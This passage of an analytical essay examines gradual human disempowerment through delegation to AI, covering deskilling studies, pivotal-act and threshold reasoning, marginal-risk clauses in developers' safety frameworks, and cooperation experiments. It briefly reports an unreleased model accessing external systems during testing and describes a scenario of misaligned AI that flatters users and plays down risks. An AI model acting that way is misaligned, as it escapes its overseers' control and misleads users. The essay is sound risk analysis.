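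Park and colleagues also score real AI systems on this scale. They divide a model's score on each of four tests (general knowledge, programming, medicine and law) by an expert human's score, cap each ratio at 1 and average the four. GPT-3.5 scored 0.57. GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, or 0.83 under an analysis that rates its bar exam result lower, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 in April 2025.

By this measure, AI passed the critical level more than three years ago, and human capability has not visibly collapsed. This does not refute the model, which describes where a society ends up, not how quickly it gets there. The forgetting rates that Park and colleagues derive from earlier studies range from 0.002 a month for airline pilots to 0.02 a week for doctors. Over the 45 months from March 2023 to December 2026, people who relied on AI as steadily as the subjects of those studies relied on their tools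 would have lost about 9 percent of their skill at the pilots' rate and about 98 percent at the doctors', a range so wide that almost any observation would fit it. Test scores are also a poor guide to whether AI can do a whole job, and Park and colleagues treat the figures as upper bounds.

### What the data support

Each forgetting rate is calculated from a single measured decline, so it was bound to fit. The stronger test uses 102 data points from the mathematics scores of 15-year-olds in 15 countries on the international PISA tests. A version of the first equation with three adjustable numbers accounts for about 95 percent of the variation. But this test concerns the internet, not AI, and scores that drift down over two decades cannot show what happens at a tipping point.

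Park and colleagues think the evidence supports the rates at which skills decay, but not the two stable states or the threshold, which they call "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact". They propose two tests. If the model is right, people's capability should fall abruptly as AI improves, and it should not recover in the same way once the AI is gone.

In this model, a society must end up delegating either nothing or everything, which makes a tipping point between the two almost inevitable. It cannot settle at delegating half its tasks while staying good at the rest. Yet many people do seem to divide tasks this way stably, using a calculator for long division and doing small sums in their heads. Park and colleagues attribute the safety of calculators to how little of people's thinking they replace.

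The claim that dependence is irreversible is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper describes recovery as orders of magnitude slower than the original loss, and its supplement gives about 2,000 time units for going from zero to half of full capability. Solving the equation gives about 92 units if people stop using AI altogether. Recovering from 0.01 to 0.5 of full capability takes 78 units, a figure that also appears in the main text, while falling from 0.5 to 0.01 under complete delegation takes about 130. So in this model people can relearn faster than they forget. They stay dependent because the AI is still available and still better than they are, so they go back to it.

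Another gap is that *H* measures how well people do certain tasks, while the catastrophe at issue is people losing the ability to control their societies. For example, citizens who have forgotten how to calculate a tax bill may still be able to vote out the government that set the tax.

### Lock-in

If temptation rather than inability keeps people dependent, the relevant threshold may concern how people behave as a group. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, treats delegation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if all cooperated. Checking an AI's answer takes time, and most of the benefit goes to other people, who can then trust what they read, so each person has a reason to skip it. If everyone does, shared standards of evidence decline, and Hila calls the result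 "sociotechnical lock-in".

Hila draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people often act only once enough others have done so. At a party where nobody is dancing, one bold guest may prompt a second to join, the two of them may prompt a third, and so on until almost everyone is dancing. A single act can have a large effect this way, but only if other people's thresholds happen to lie close together.

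Hila thinks people can leave the end state, which Park and colleagues consider permanent. In Hila's account, the patterns people settle into are only locally stable and can change when some quantity passes a critical value. For example, a user who finds enough errors in a chatbot's answers stops relying on it. Professional norms, such as an obligation to verify, could also move a whole group out of a bad pattern. On this view, a society could cross a threshold out of dependence as well as into it.

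Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues more pessimistically that governments spend their money and assign their best analysts to visible crises, and so lose the people who could question what AI systems recommend. Once the capacity to question these recommendations falls below a critical level, rebuilding it costs more than any government has reason to spend. In Sahoo's simulation, capacity falls below that level within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as a right to contest automated decisions. Because the critical level is an assumption of the model, the simulation is not evidence that one exists.

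### Studies of lost skills

Experiments can at least show whether people get worse at what they delegate. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of the classroom studies. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 1,000 students, in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school, to one of three groups for four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another could also use GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, and the third had a version designed to give hints rather than answers.

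*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the ordinary chatbot improved students' results during practice by 48 percent and the hint-giving tutor by 127 percent. The students then took an exam without any AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 percent worse than those who had practiced without a chatbot, but the tutor's design largely prevented this harm.

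Park and colleagues convert the 17 percent into a forgetting rate of 0.047 per session, but that figure comes from comparing the students with other students, not with their own earlier performance. Teenagers who copy answers may be learning less rather than forgetting what they knew, which is still a loss.

Evidence about experienced workers comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these examinations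 before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648).

The study was not a randomised trial, and critics have found several problems with it. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and two related measures, including the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly.

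A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
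|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss, since its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall to about 23 percent. But it gives little support to the idea that months of assistance ruin a doctor's unaided performance.

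Some effects of delegation appear quickly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had used AI for arithmetic and reading tasks for 10 to 15 minutes did worse and gave up more often after losing it than people who had never had it. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that later performance depended more on how much of the reasoning people still did themselves than on how often they asked the AI for help.

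Together, these studies make it likely that delegating a task can weaken people's ability to do it, at least in some settings. None of them shows a threshold beyond which ability drops suddenly, but most could not have detected one. The Polish study compares one level of exposure with none, and two points are as consistent with a steady decline as with a sudden drop. To find a threshold, researchers would need to follow many groups for years, with each group delegating a different share of its work. The puzzle experiment comes closest because it relates skill to different amounts of independent thought. The relationship was gradual, but the experiment was short and covered only one task.

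### Taking the work back

If people can reverse delegation, a long series of steps doesn't have to include a point of no return. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes the loss of an existing skill as the easiest of AI's effects on learners to reverse, at least in principle, because a hospital can bring back the practice that AI displaced. The loss is also the easiest effect to notice, because people start failing assessments they used to pass.

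The US aviation regulator has recommended that airline pilots do more manual flying, and Park and colleagues simulated similar rules for AI use. With *K* at 0.90, average capability rose from 0.16 to 0.31 when people had to do a fifth of their tasks without AI, and to 0.53 when they had to do two fifths without it. In another simulation, making the AI unavailable a quarter of the time raised capability from 0.13 to 0.35.

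All of this works best while somebody still has the skill. In the simulations, 2 percent of people leave at each time step and newcomers start at the average level of those who remain, so people who join after a skill has been lost start without it. Universities and written records could slow this loss. Park and colleagues found that recovery was almost three times as fast when people kept a larger base from which to relearn.

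Gradual harm may also go unnoticed for longer than a failed assessment. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that safety testing concentrates on dramatic events and single bad outputs, and so overlooks harm that builds up through repeated use without any one clearly harmful event. They accept that later intervention can correct an early mistake or weaken a harmful pattern, but somebody has to notice the pattern first.

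Ecosystems close to a tipping point often recover more slowly from small disturbances. Park and colleagues suggest watching for the same slowdown in measures of human skill, as one possible warning sign. A ministry, for example, might track how long it takes to go back to manual work.

The 10 percent in the running example is the chance of a *permanent* loss of control, so it already allows for reversal. Someone who thinks people would usually change course in time should start from a lower figure.

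### Whether delegation is the real danger

A different kind of sceptic accepts that people will delegate nearly everything but doubts that delegation itself is the threat. In his rough notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that the most convincing versions of Kulveit and colleagues' thesis depend on one of two other problems. Either the AI systems are *misaligned*, meaning they do not pursue what people want, or a small group of people ends up with most of the power.

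Davidson accepts that wages will disappear, but points out that people will still own the companies and the machines. Those owners would receive the income from AI, and governments could tax any income that AI systems somehow earned for themselves. People with money would also still decide which films and ideas succeed, even if AI produced all of them. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. Their AI systems, if aligned, will warn them that they are about to lose control, and Davidson sees no reason why so few people could not agree to stop. He guesses that all humans losing their power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

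He also thinks society can deal with gradual problems as they emerge. An AI takeover or a coup might be impossible to resist by the time anyone sees it coming, whereas a slow loss of influence leaves people time to study the problem with AI's help. This argument is persuasive if the loss is a smooth decline, but much less so if there is a point of no return that nobody notices at the time, or if the people who benefit from the early stages use their new wealth to prevent a correction.

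Davidson constructs a scenario that he finds more convincing than he expected. In it, about twenty companies compete to sell AI that is slightly misaligned but does not seek power. Customers come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and they adopt beliefs that justify this choice. The careful minority deploys less AI, so its share of the world's resources shrinks.

His main argument does more to change the source of a step's risk than to remove that risk. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI systems have undetected misalignment, that 1,000 delegation steps would then have an even chance of ending in catastrophe, and that aligned systems carry no risk. The total risk is again 10 percent, and the average step again carries 800,000 expected deaths. If researchers reduced the chance of undetected misalignment to 2 percent, the average would fall to 80,000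 without anyone delegating less.

Davidson suggests that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to could be a grave mistake. If so, some steps of delegation make the outcome better.

Alignment does not prevent the other danger Davidson identifies. An automated army that does exactly what its commander wants is aligned with the commander, but it has no soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Davidson would call the result a concentration of power, since a few people would still be in control. But if it lasted, nearly everyone else would have permanently lost the ability to steer their society, and the steps that replaced the soldiers would have contributed to that loss.

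## When others will take the step anyway

A step can contribute to a loss of control without being necessary for it. If one company refuses to build machines that replace soldiers, the government can hire another. People who take such a step often say that somebody else would have taken it anyway. They can accept that their own step may be the one that reaches the threshold for losing control, but still deny that refusing would help.

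### Which purchases make a difference

Kagan explains the correction to his butcher example by imagining a day on which 67 people buy a chicken. The fiftieth sale triggers the order for a second crate of 25. But if the fiftieth buyer had walked past, the next customer would have triggered the order. The day would have ended with 66 sales and the butcher would still have ordered two crates, so none of the 67 customers made a difference, including the fiftieth.

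An act is *pivotal* if the bad outcome would not have occurred without it, given what everyone else does. If exactly 50 people buy a chicken, every purchase is pivotal, even the first of the morning, because any buyer could have prevented the second crate by staying away. If 67 people buy one, no purchase is pivotal, because one fewer buyer would not have prevented the second crate.

Kagan's argument still holds after the correction because the butcher's thresholds recur every 25 sales. The day's total is never more than 24 sales past the last threshold, so a customer who doesn't know the total still has a 1 in 25 chance of being pivotal. But a permanent loss of control may have only one threshold. If that threshold is 500 steps and people will take about 1,000 whatever any one of them does, the total will end up far past it. Although the five-hundredth step would trigger the catastrophe,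 refusing to take it wouldn't prevent the catastrophe, because the next step would trigger it instead.

The chance of being pivotal therefore depends on what a person knows about the threshold and everyone else's steps. The table assumes that there is one threshold, that all steps count equally and that refusing a step does not affect the others. Where it gives a range, every number in it is equally likely.

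| Threshold | Steps that others will take | Chance that refusing one step prevents the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 999 | 0 |
| 500 | 0 to 999 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500 | 400 to 599 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 999 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 400 to 600 | 999 | 0 |

Suppose the threshold is 500 steps and others are equally likely to take any number from 0 to 999. A step is then pivotal only if others take exactly 499, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If there is a 10 percent chance that such a threshold exists, the step again carries the average share of the risk, which is 800,000 expected deaths.

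Uncertainty about the threshold can have the same effect as uncertainty about what other people will do. If someone is sure that 999 other steps will occur, all 1,000 steps, including hers, are pivotal if the threshold is exactly 1,000, and none is otherwise. But if she is confident that the total will go well past any plausible threshold, her step has zero chance of being pivotal. Her situation is the reverse of that of Budolfson's T-shirt customer, who knows that sales will fall well short of a threshold.

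### How competition makes refusal matter less

The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe makes it more likely that the total will go well past the threshold. Hila draws on the economist Brian Arthur, who showed that a technology can become more attractive as more people adopt it, because users learn how to use it, products work together and costs fall. This can happen even if a better alternative exists. If delegation works this way, the number of steps will probably end up either very low or very high.

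For example, suppose there is a 45 percent chance that others take fewer than 100 steps, a 45 percent chance that they take more than 900, and a 10 percent chance that they take any number from 0 to 999, each equally likely. If the threshold is 500 steps, the chance that a step is pivotal falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and its expected harm falls from 800,000 deaths to 80,000.

Rivals can also replace a step that somebody refuses. When the fiftieth chicken buyer stays away, the day's total falls by one, because the fifty-first was going to buy a chicken anyway. But if a software company declines to automate a ministry's benefits office and a competitor takes the contract, the number of steps doesn't fall, so the refusal changes nothing even if the total lands exactly on the threshold. If a competitor would take the contract nine times in ten, the company should divide its chance of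 being pivotal by ten.

The ministry's position is different, because no other ministry can automate its office. So "somebody else will do it" is a better excuse for people who sell AI systems than for people who decide whether to use them.

### What a delay is worth

Refusing a step may delay crossing the threshold even if it can't prevent it. If people take 50 steps a year, taking one fewer delays the crossing by about a week. Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live, and the catastrophe would be as bad as everyone losing all of those years. A week is about 1/2,000 of 40 years, so delaying a certain catastrophe by a week is worth as much as saving 4 million people. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the delay is worth 400,000 expected lives, which is half the average step's share of the risk.

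This is a surprisingly large value for a refusal that prevents nothing, but it depends heavily on the pace of delegation. At 500 steps a year, the delay would last less than a day and be worth 40,000 expected lives. A refusal causes no delay if it comes after the crossing or if a competitor makes up for it at once.

Researchers could also use the extra time to reduce the risk. If another year before the crossing would let them lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, another week would lower it by about 0.02 points, saving about 1.6 million lives in expectation. But a delay also postpones the benefits of delegation, which could be large if AI is speeding up medical research.

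### Large actors and imitators

Some actors take many steps. Suppose a government is responsible for 200 of the 1,000 steps, and the threshold is 900. Refusing one would leave 999 and change nothing, but refusing all 200 would leave 800 and prevent the catastrophe. The government would be wrong to approve each step on the ground that this step alone makes no difference. If the threshold is 500, though, the other 800 steps would cross it anyway.

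An AI developer can have influence beyond its own use of AI, because releasing a model makes thousands of delegation steps easier for other people. It also faces direct competition, since many customers can switch to another model.

A refusal may also change what others do. Kagan sets such effects aside when he discusses a customer who knows the day's sales, but he thinks they are often significant and may be decisive. Suppose one company's refusal has a 1 percent chance of leading to an agreement that keeps delegation below the threshold. If the chance of catastrophe is otherwise 10 percent, the refusal saves an expected 8 million lives, ten times the average share.

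How plausible this is depends partly on how many actors there are. Hila cites the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that people are more tempted to leave a common effort to others as the group grows. Hila also cites Elinor Ostrom, who found that people cooperate better than such theories predict when they deal with each other repeatedly and can communicate. On both accounts, a handful of leading AI developers should find it easier to respond to each other's restraint than the millions of firms that use their products.

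This was recently tested. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down the improvement of its most capable models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a blog post critical of Anthropic. Agreeing in public is easy, but on 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

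It is too early to know whether rivals will hold back releases in response. OpenAI had already paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in August. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) links that pause to an unreleased OpenAI model that had accessed external systems during testing, so the pause is weak evidence about whether one developer's restraint leads another to hold back.

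Restraint could even make matters worse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep building AI, but it isn't obviously wrong. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that the size of the risk is not fixed, and that when many actors can build powerful AI, it matters a great deal how each of them does so.

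### Marginal risk and its baselines

AI developers use similar reasoning when they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. They often assess its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds compared with a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines, including what humans can do, the AI models available in 2023, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model.

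*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Developers are inconsistent about which they use. Alaga and Chen warn that each model may look safe against a post-AI baseline while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

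Suppose each new release adds half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, and developers refuse to release any model that raises that chance more than one point above a baseline. If the baseline is the world without modern AI, the third release fails because it would bring the total increase to 1.5 points. If the baseline includes every model already released, every release passes, and after 20 of them the chance of catastrophe has risen by 10 points without any developer breaking the rule.

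Comparing a model with its rivals can correctly measure the difference one release makes without showing whether the total risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes risk management as eliminating risks or reducing them to an acceptable level, and warns that some emerging safety practices for frontier AI may undermine established methods. If two developers have each released an equally dangerous model, each may truthfully say that withdrawing its own would not help while the other's remained available. Both models would then stay on the market, even though withdrawing both would remove the danger.

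Developers may also be wrong to think that their own release adds no risk. Williams and colleagues point out that a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, may find it hard to switch, or may get more help from two models than from one. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful medical advice, probably increase with the number of people who use poorly protected models. A developer has to judge its rival's capabilities and safeguards, which it often cannot observe.

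Each act may have its own chance of causing a loss of control, regardless of what others do, rather than counting toward a shared threshold. Kagan mentions in a note that in such a case, whether a given act matters no longer depends on the total number of acts. Williams and colleagues describe a risky model with a 1 percent chance of causing a loss-of-control event, and say that a second such model could double the probability. With ten such models and independent risks, the total chance is 9.6 percent, and withdrawing one lowers it to 8.6 percent.

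But if each of the ten has a 50 percent chance, the total risk is 99.9 percent, and withdrawing one lowers it only to 99.8 percent. Each model is then fifty times as dangerous but has only about a ninth of the marginal risk, because its rivals are so dangerous too. A developer that looked only at marginal risk would have less reason to be careful as the others became more reckless.

If others will take the step anyway, the harm is overdetermined. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who spends his career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. If none of the mines protects him, each operator can argue that he would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every operator liable.

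This does not mean that each mine's precautions would have prevented a fifth of the harm. Kagan objects to dividing results equally in this way. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, crediting each with five lives would wrongly suggest that the fifth person should stay rather than leave to save somebody else. The courts' rule can still be useful because it gives every mine an incentive to protect its workers whatever the other mines do.

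### What developers' frameworks allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage the most serious risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. The table summarises the versions they examined, except for Anthropic's, which is from July 2026.

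| Developer | Date of framework | Provision that bears on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | Counts a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without it |
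| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to existing tools, including openly available models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | May cite rivals' risks when justifying a decision to proceed |

Meta's definition comes closest to testing whether a release is pivotal. But if two models could each enable the same attack, the definition, read literally, oddly counts neither as critical, because the attack could still occur using the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

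Under its clause, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This last condition slows a race to the bottom but doesn't stop one. If five developers have safeguards of strength 10 and one drops to 4, the other four could drop to 5 and still have stronger safeguards than the first. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach, but by August it was preparing a new version, according to eWeek.

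Anthropic's position has changed more. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In October 2024, it added that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. It rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

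In the current version, Anthropic makes two promises to delay that depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match their overall level of protection. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it makes no equivalent promise for when some competitors are close behind and careless. Its restraint is least likely to prevent a catastrophe by itself in that case, and the total risk may be highest.

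Some of the rules make this reasoning harder to hide. When Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk, it must describe how its models and protections compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument is a major reason for a decision to proceed, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small.

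Other industries rarely make this kind of comparison. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it reduce safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### Cooperation near an uncertain threshold

If no single refusal is likely to prevent a catastrophe, people may need to hold back together. Two experiments suggest that uncertainty about the threshold for catastrophe makes this much harder. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students played a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned each member €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each member lost a much larger sum.

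The players could propose a group target and pledge a contribution before they decided, but neither was binding. Ten groups played each of four versions of the game. In two versions, the players knew that the group needed 150 chips. In the other two, the number was equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200, and they learned it only afterwards. The loss was either €15 or an unknown amount between €10 and €20.

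| What the players knew | Average chips per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Players cooperated just as well when they didn't know how bad the catastrophe would be, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know the threshold. Players who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than the others and then contributed about half as much. Sixteen of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold contributed so little that the loss was certain.

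Most players in those groups could honestly have said that their own contribution made no difference. In a group that bought 77 chips, a member who had contributed 8 could have raised the total to 89 by contributing all 20, which was still below the lowest possible threshold. But the group fell that far short only because so many members had held back.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty it takes. They reported results for 500 students, again in groups of ten, with ten groups for each of five ranges. The loss was always €15.

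| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98 percent |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80 percent |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55 percent |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46 percent |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18 percent |

With a range of 145 to 155, the other six groups still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. With a range of 140 to 160, every group suffered the loss. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those from 2012, so they may come from the same groups and not be independent confirmation.

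Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sharp change between the ranges of 10 and 20 chips. Suppose a group will reach the top of the range if one player buys her last €1 chip. The chip would earn her €0.05, so keeping the money saves her €0.95. But if the range is *R* chips wide, keeping the money also gives her a 1 in *R* chance of losing €15. Buying the chip is therefore in her own interest only if 15/*R* is at least 0.95, so *R* can be at most about 15.8.

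The group can gain from a chip that loses money for the player who buys it. When the range is 100 chips wide, the player's last chip is worth €0.20 to her: €0.15 from the lower chance of a loss and €0.05 from the ordinary return. It is worth the same to each of the other nine, so the group gains €2 for a chip that costs €1. Under the triggering argument, she would have reason to buy it, because the expected harm to everyone counts. A company that counts only its own losses could reach the opposite conclusion about delegation, even if it accepted every probability in the argument.

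The students played the real game once, anonymously and for small sums. Leading AI developers know who their rivals are and deal with them repeatedly, which may make cooperation easier. But the students knew the exact range of possible thresholds, and nobody knows that range for delegation. Narrowing that range a little through research might not change behaviour if it left people on the wrong side of the dividing line.

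Barrett and Dannenberg suggest changing the incentives instead. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that don't take part, so a country has a reason to join as long as it expects others to join. Governments could similarly refuse to buy software from companies that remove agreed human checks. A company would then have a commercial reason to keep those checks, even if it believed that keeping them would make no difference to whether people cross the threshold.

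## Very small chances of harm and the benefits of a step

Someone who knows that nobody else would take her step can still defend taking it. She might accept that it has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe, but think it is acceptable to ignore chances that small. Or she might think that the step does enough good to justify the risk.

### The nuclear engineer

Parfit lists ignoring very small chances as one of the mistakes people make in moral mathematics. His first example is voting. On one estimate, a voter in a large, closely contested state has about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. There were 200 million Americans when Parfit wrote, so the expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate was twice what the average American would gain from that candidate's victory. An altruist therefore has reason to vote if the average gain is more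 than half the burden of voting.

Parfit allows that it may be irrational to consider a 1 in a million chance of accidentally killing one person. But he thinks a nuclear engineer must not ignore the same chance of killing a million people. Engineers must also take small chances seriously when the chances are taken many times. Suppose each component of a reactor has a 1 in a million chance, every day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With 100 reactors of 1,000 components each, engineers who ignored these chances could expect a catastrophe about every ten days.

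A government that takes thousands of delegation steps is in much the same position as these engineers. Someone who takes only one step runs the risk only once, but the stakes are still very high. If a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is spread evenly over a million steps, each step carries 800 expected deaths. An engineer who accepted a 1 in 1,250 chance of killing a million people would do the same expected harm.

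### Cutoffs for risk

Risk analysts call the opposite policy the *de minimis principle*, which holds that people may ignore a small enough risk, or at least treat it very differently from larger ones. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, distinguish a version based only on the probability of harm from one based on the expected harm. A commonly discussed cutoff for the first is 1 in a million. Monton defends a principle of this kind in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that we should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake.

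Such a cutoff is attractive partly because, as Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory*, it lets theories with absolute duties give guidance about risky acts. Without a cutoff, for example, an absolute duty not to kill might forbid people to drive.

Choosing the cutoff is harder. According to *Summary: Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, an account of a working paper by Petra Kosonen, the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000 because most people ignore the chance of a 56-year-old dying on a given day, which was that size. The mathematician Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. If a sequence of 1,000 steps has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the average step is at Buffon's cutoff and well above Condorcet's.

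A more serious problem is that whether a risk counts depends on how people divide up their acts. Suppose we ignore any chance below 1 in a million. If a 10 percent risk of catastrophe is spread evenly over a million steps, each step has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing it, so we would ignore every step, even though nobody would ignore the total risk. If people make the same changes in 1,000 larger steps, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance and every one counts. A company could even avoid having its risk counted by automating 20 of the million tasks in 20 separate decisions, whereas a single decision to automate the same 20 would carry a chance of 2 in a million and would count.

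In *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality*, Hiller describes a driver who wants to cross the United States without feeling guilty about the emissions. If the whole trip is above the cutoff but a short drive is not, she can avoid guilt by planning the trip as a series of drives from one town to the next. Hiller finds this absurd. Using expected harm avoids the problem because the expected harms of the short drives add up to that of the whole trip.

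A cutoff for expected harm doesn't solve the problem. If people could ignore any step with less than one expected death, they would still have to count each of a million steps, because each carries 800 expected deaths. But if the same risk were divided among a billion steps, each would carry only 0.8, and people could ignore them all.

### Judging the steps together

The natural fix is to apply the cutoff to all the steps together. Lundgren and Stefánsson think this leads to a dilemma, which they illustrate with chemicals. Suppose a small town may ignore a 1 in a million risk of death to each resident, but a whole country may not. If 10,000 towns of 1,000 people each allow a chemical with this risk, the expected number of deaths is ten, and at least one is almost certain. Letting every town ignore the risk therefore means treating a nearly certain death as negligible.

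If regulators instead apply the rule to the whole population, they must also consider people not yet born and chemicals not yet introduced. Lundgren and Stefánsson think no real decision-maker could do this. Applying the rule this way would also defeat a main purpose of a cutoff, which is to save people from having to work out every risk. Similarly, an official deciding on one delegation step would need to estimate the risk of the entire sequence before she could ignore the risk of her own step.

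They also argue that ignoring small risks entirely gives the wrong answer in simple choices. Suppose two paints for a playground are identical, except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer for children with a rare condition. If that risk is below the cutoff, the principle ranks the paints as equally good, though the safer one is plainly better. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* argues that the same problem arises if the cutoff depends on how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable it is. Using small risks only to break ties would not be enough, because the more dangerous paint would then rank higher if it were a penny cheaper.

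Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, respond to Aven and Seif, who defend the de minimis principle as useful for handling risk in practice. Aven and Seif seem right if the principle is only a rule of thumb, since nobody can consider every remote danger before acting. Hiller proposes such a rule: someone who is already reasonably ignoring one consideration in a decision may also ignore others that carry no more weight.

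A comparison with driving shows how few risks people could ignore under this rule. Hiller cites a figure of 1.11 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2019, so a ten-mile drive has about a 1 in 9 million chance of killing somebody, which drivers routinely ignore. A delegation step with a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe is about as likely to go wrong, but the harm would be 8 billion deaths instead of one, so people could not ignore it under Hiller's rule. He also warns that applying the rule enough times could add up to something important. He cites an estimate that each cigarette shortens a smoker's life by 11 minutes. Somebody who ignored that loss and smoked 20 cigarettes a day for four decades would lose about six years of life.

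### When tiny chances take over

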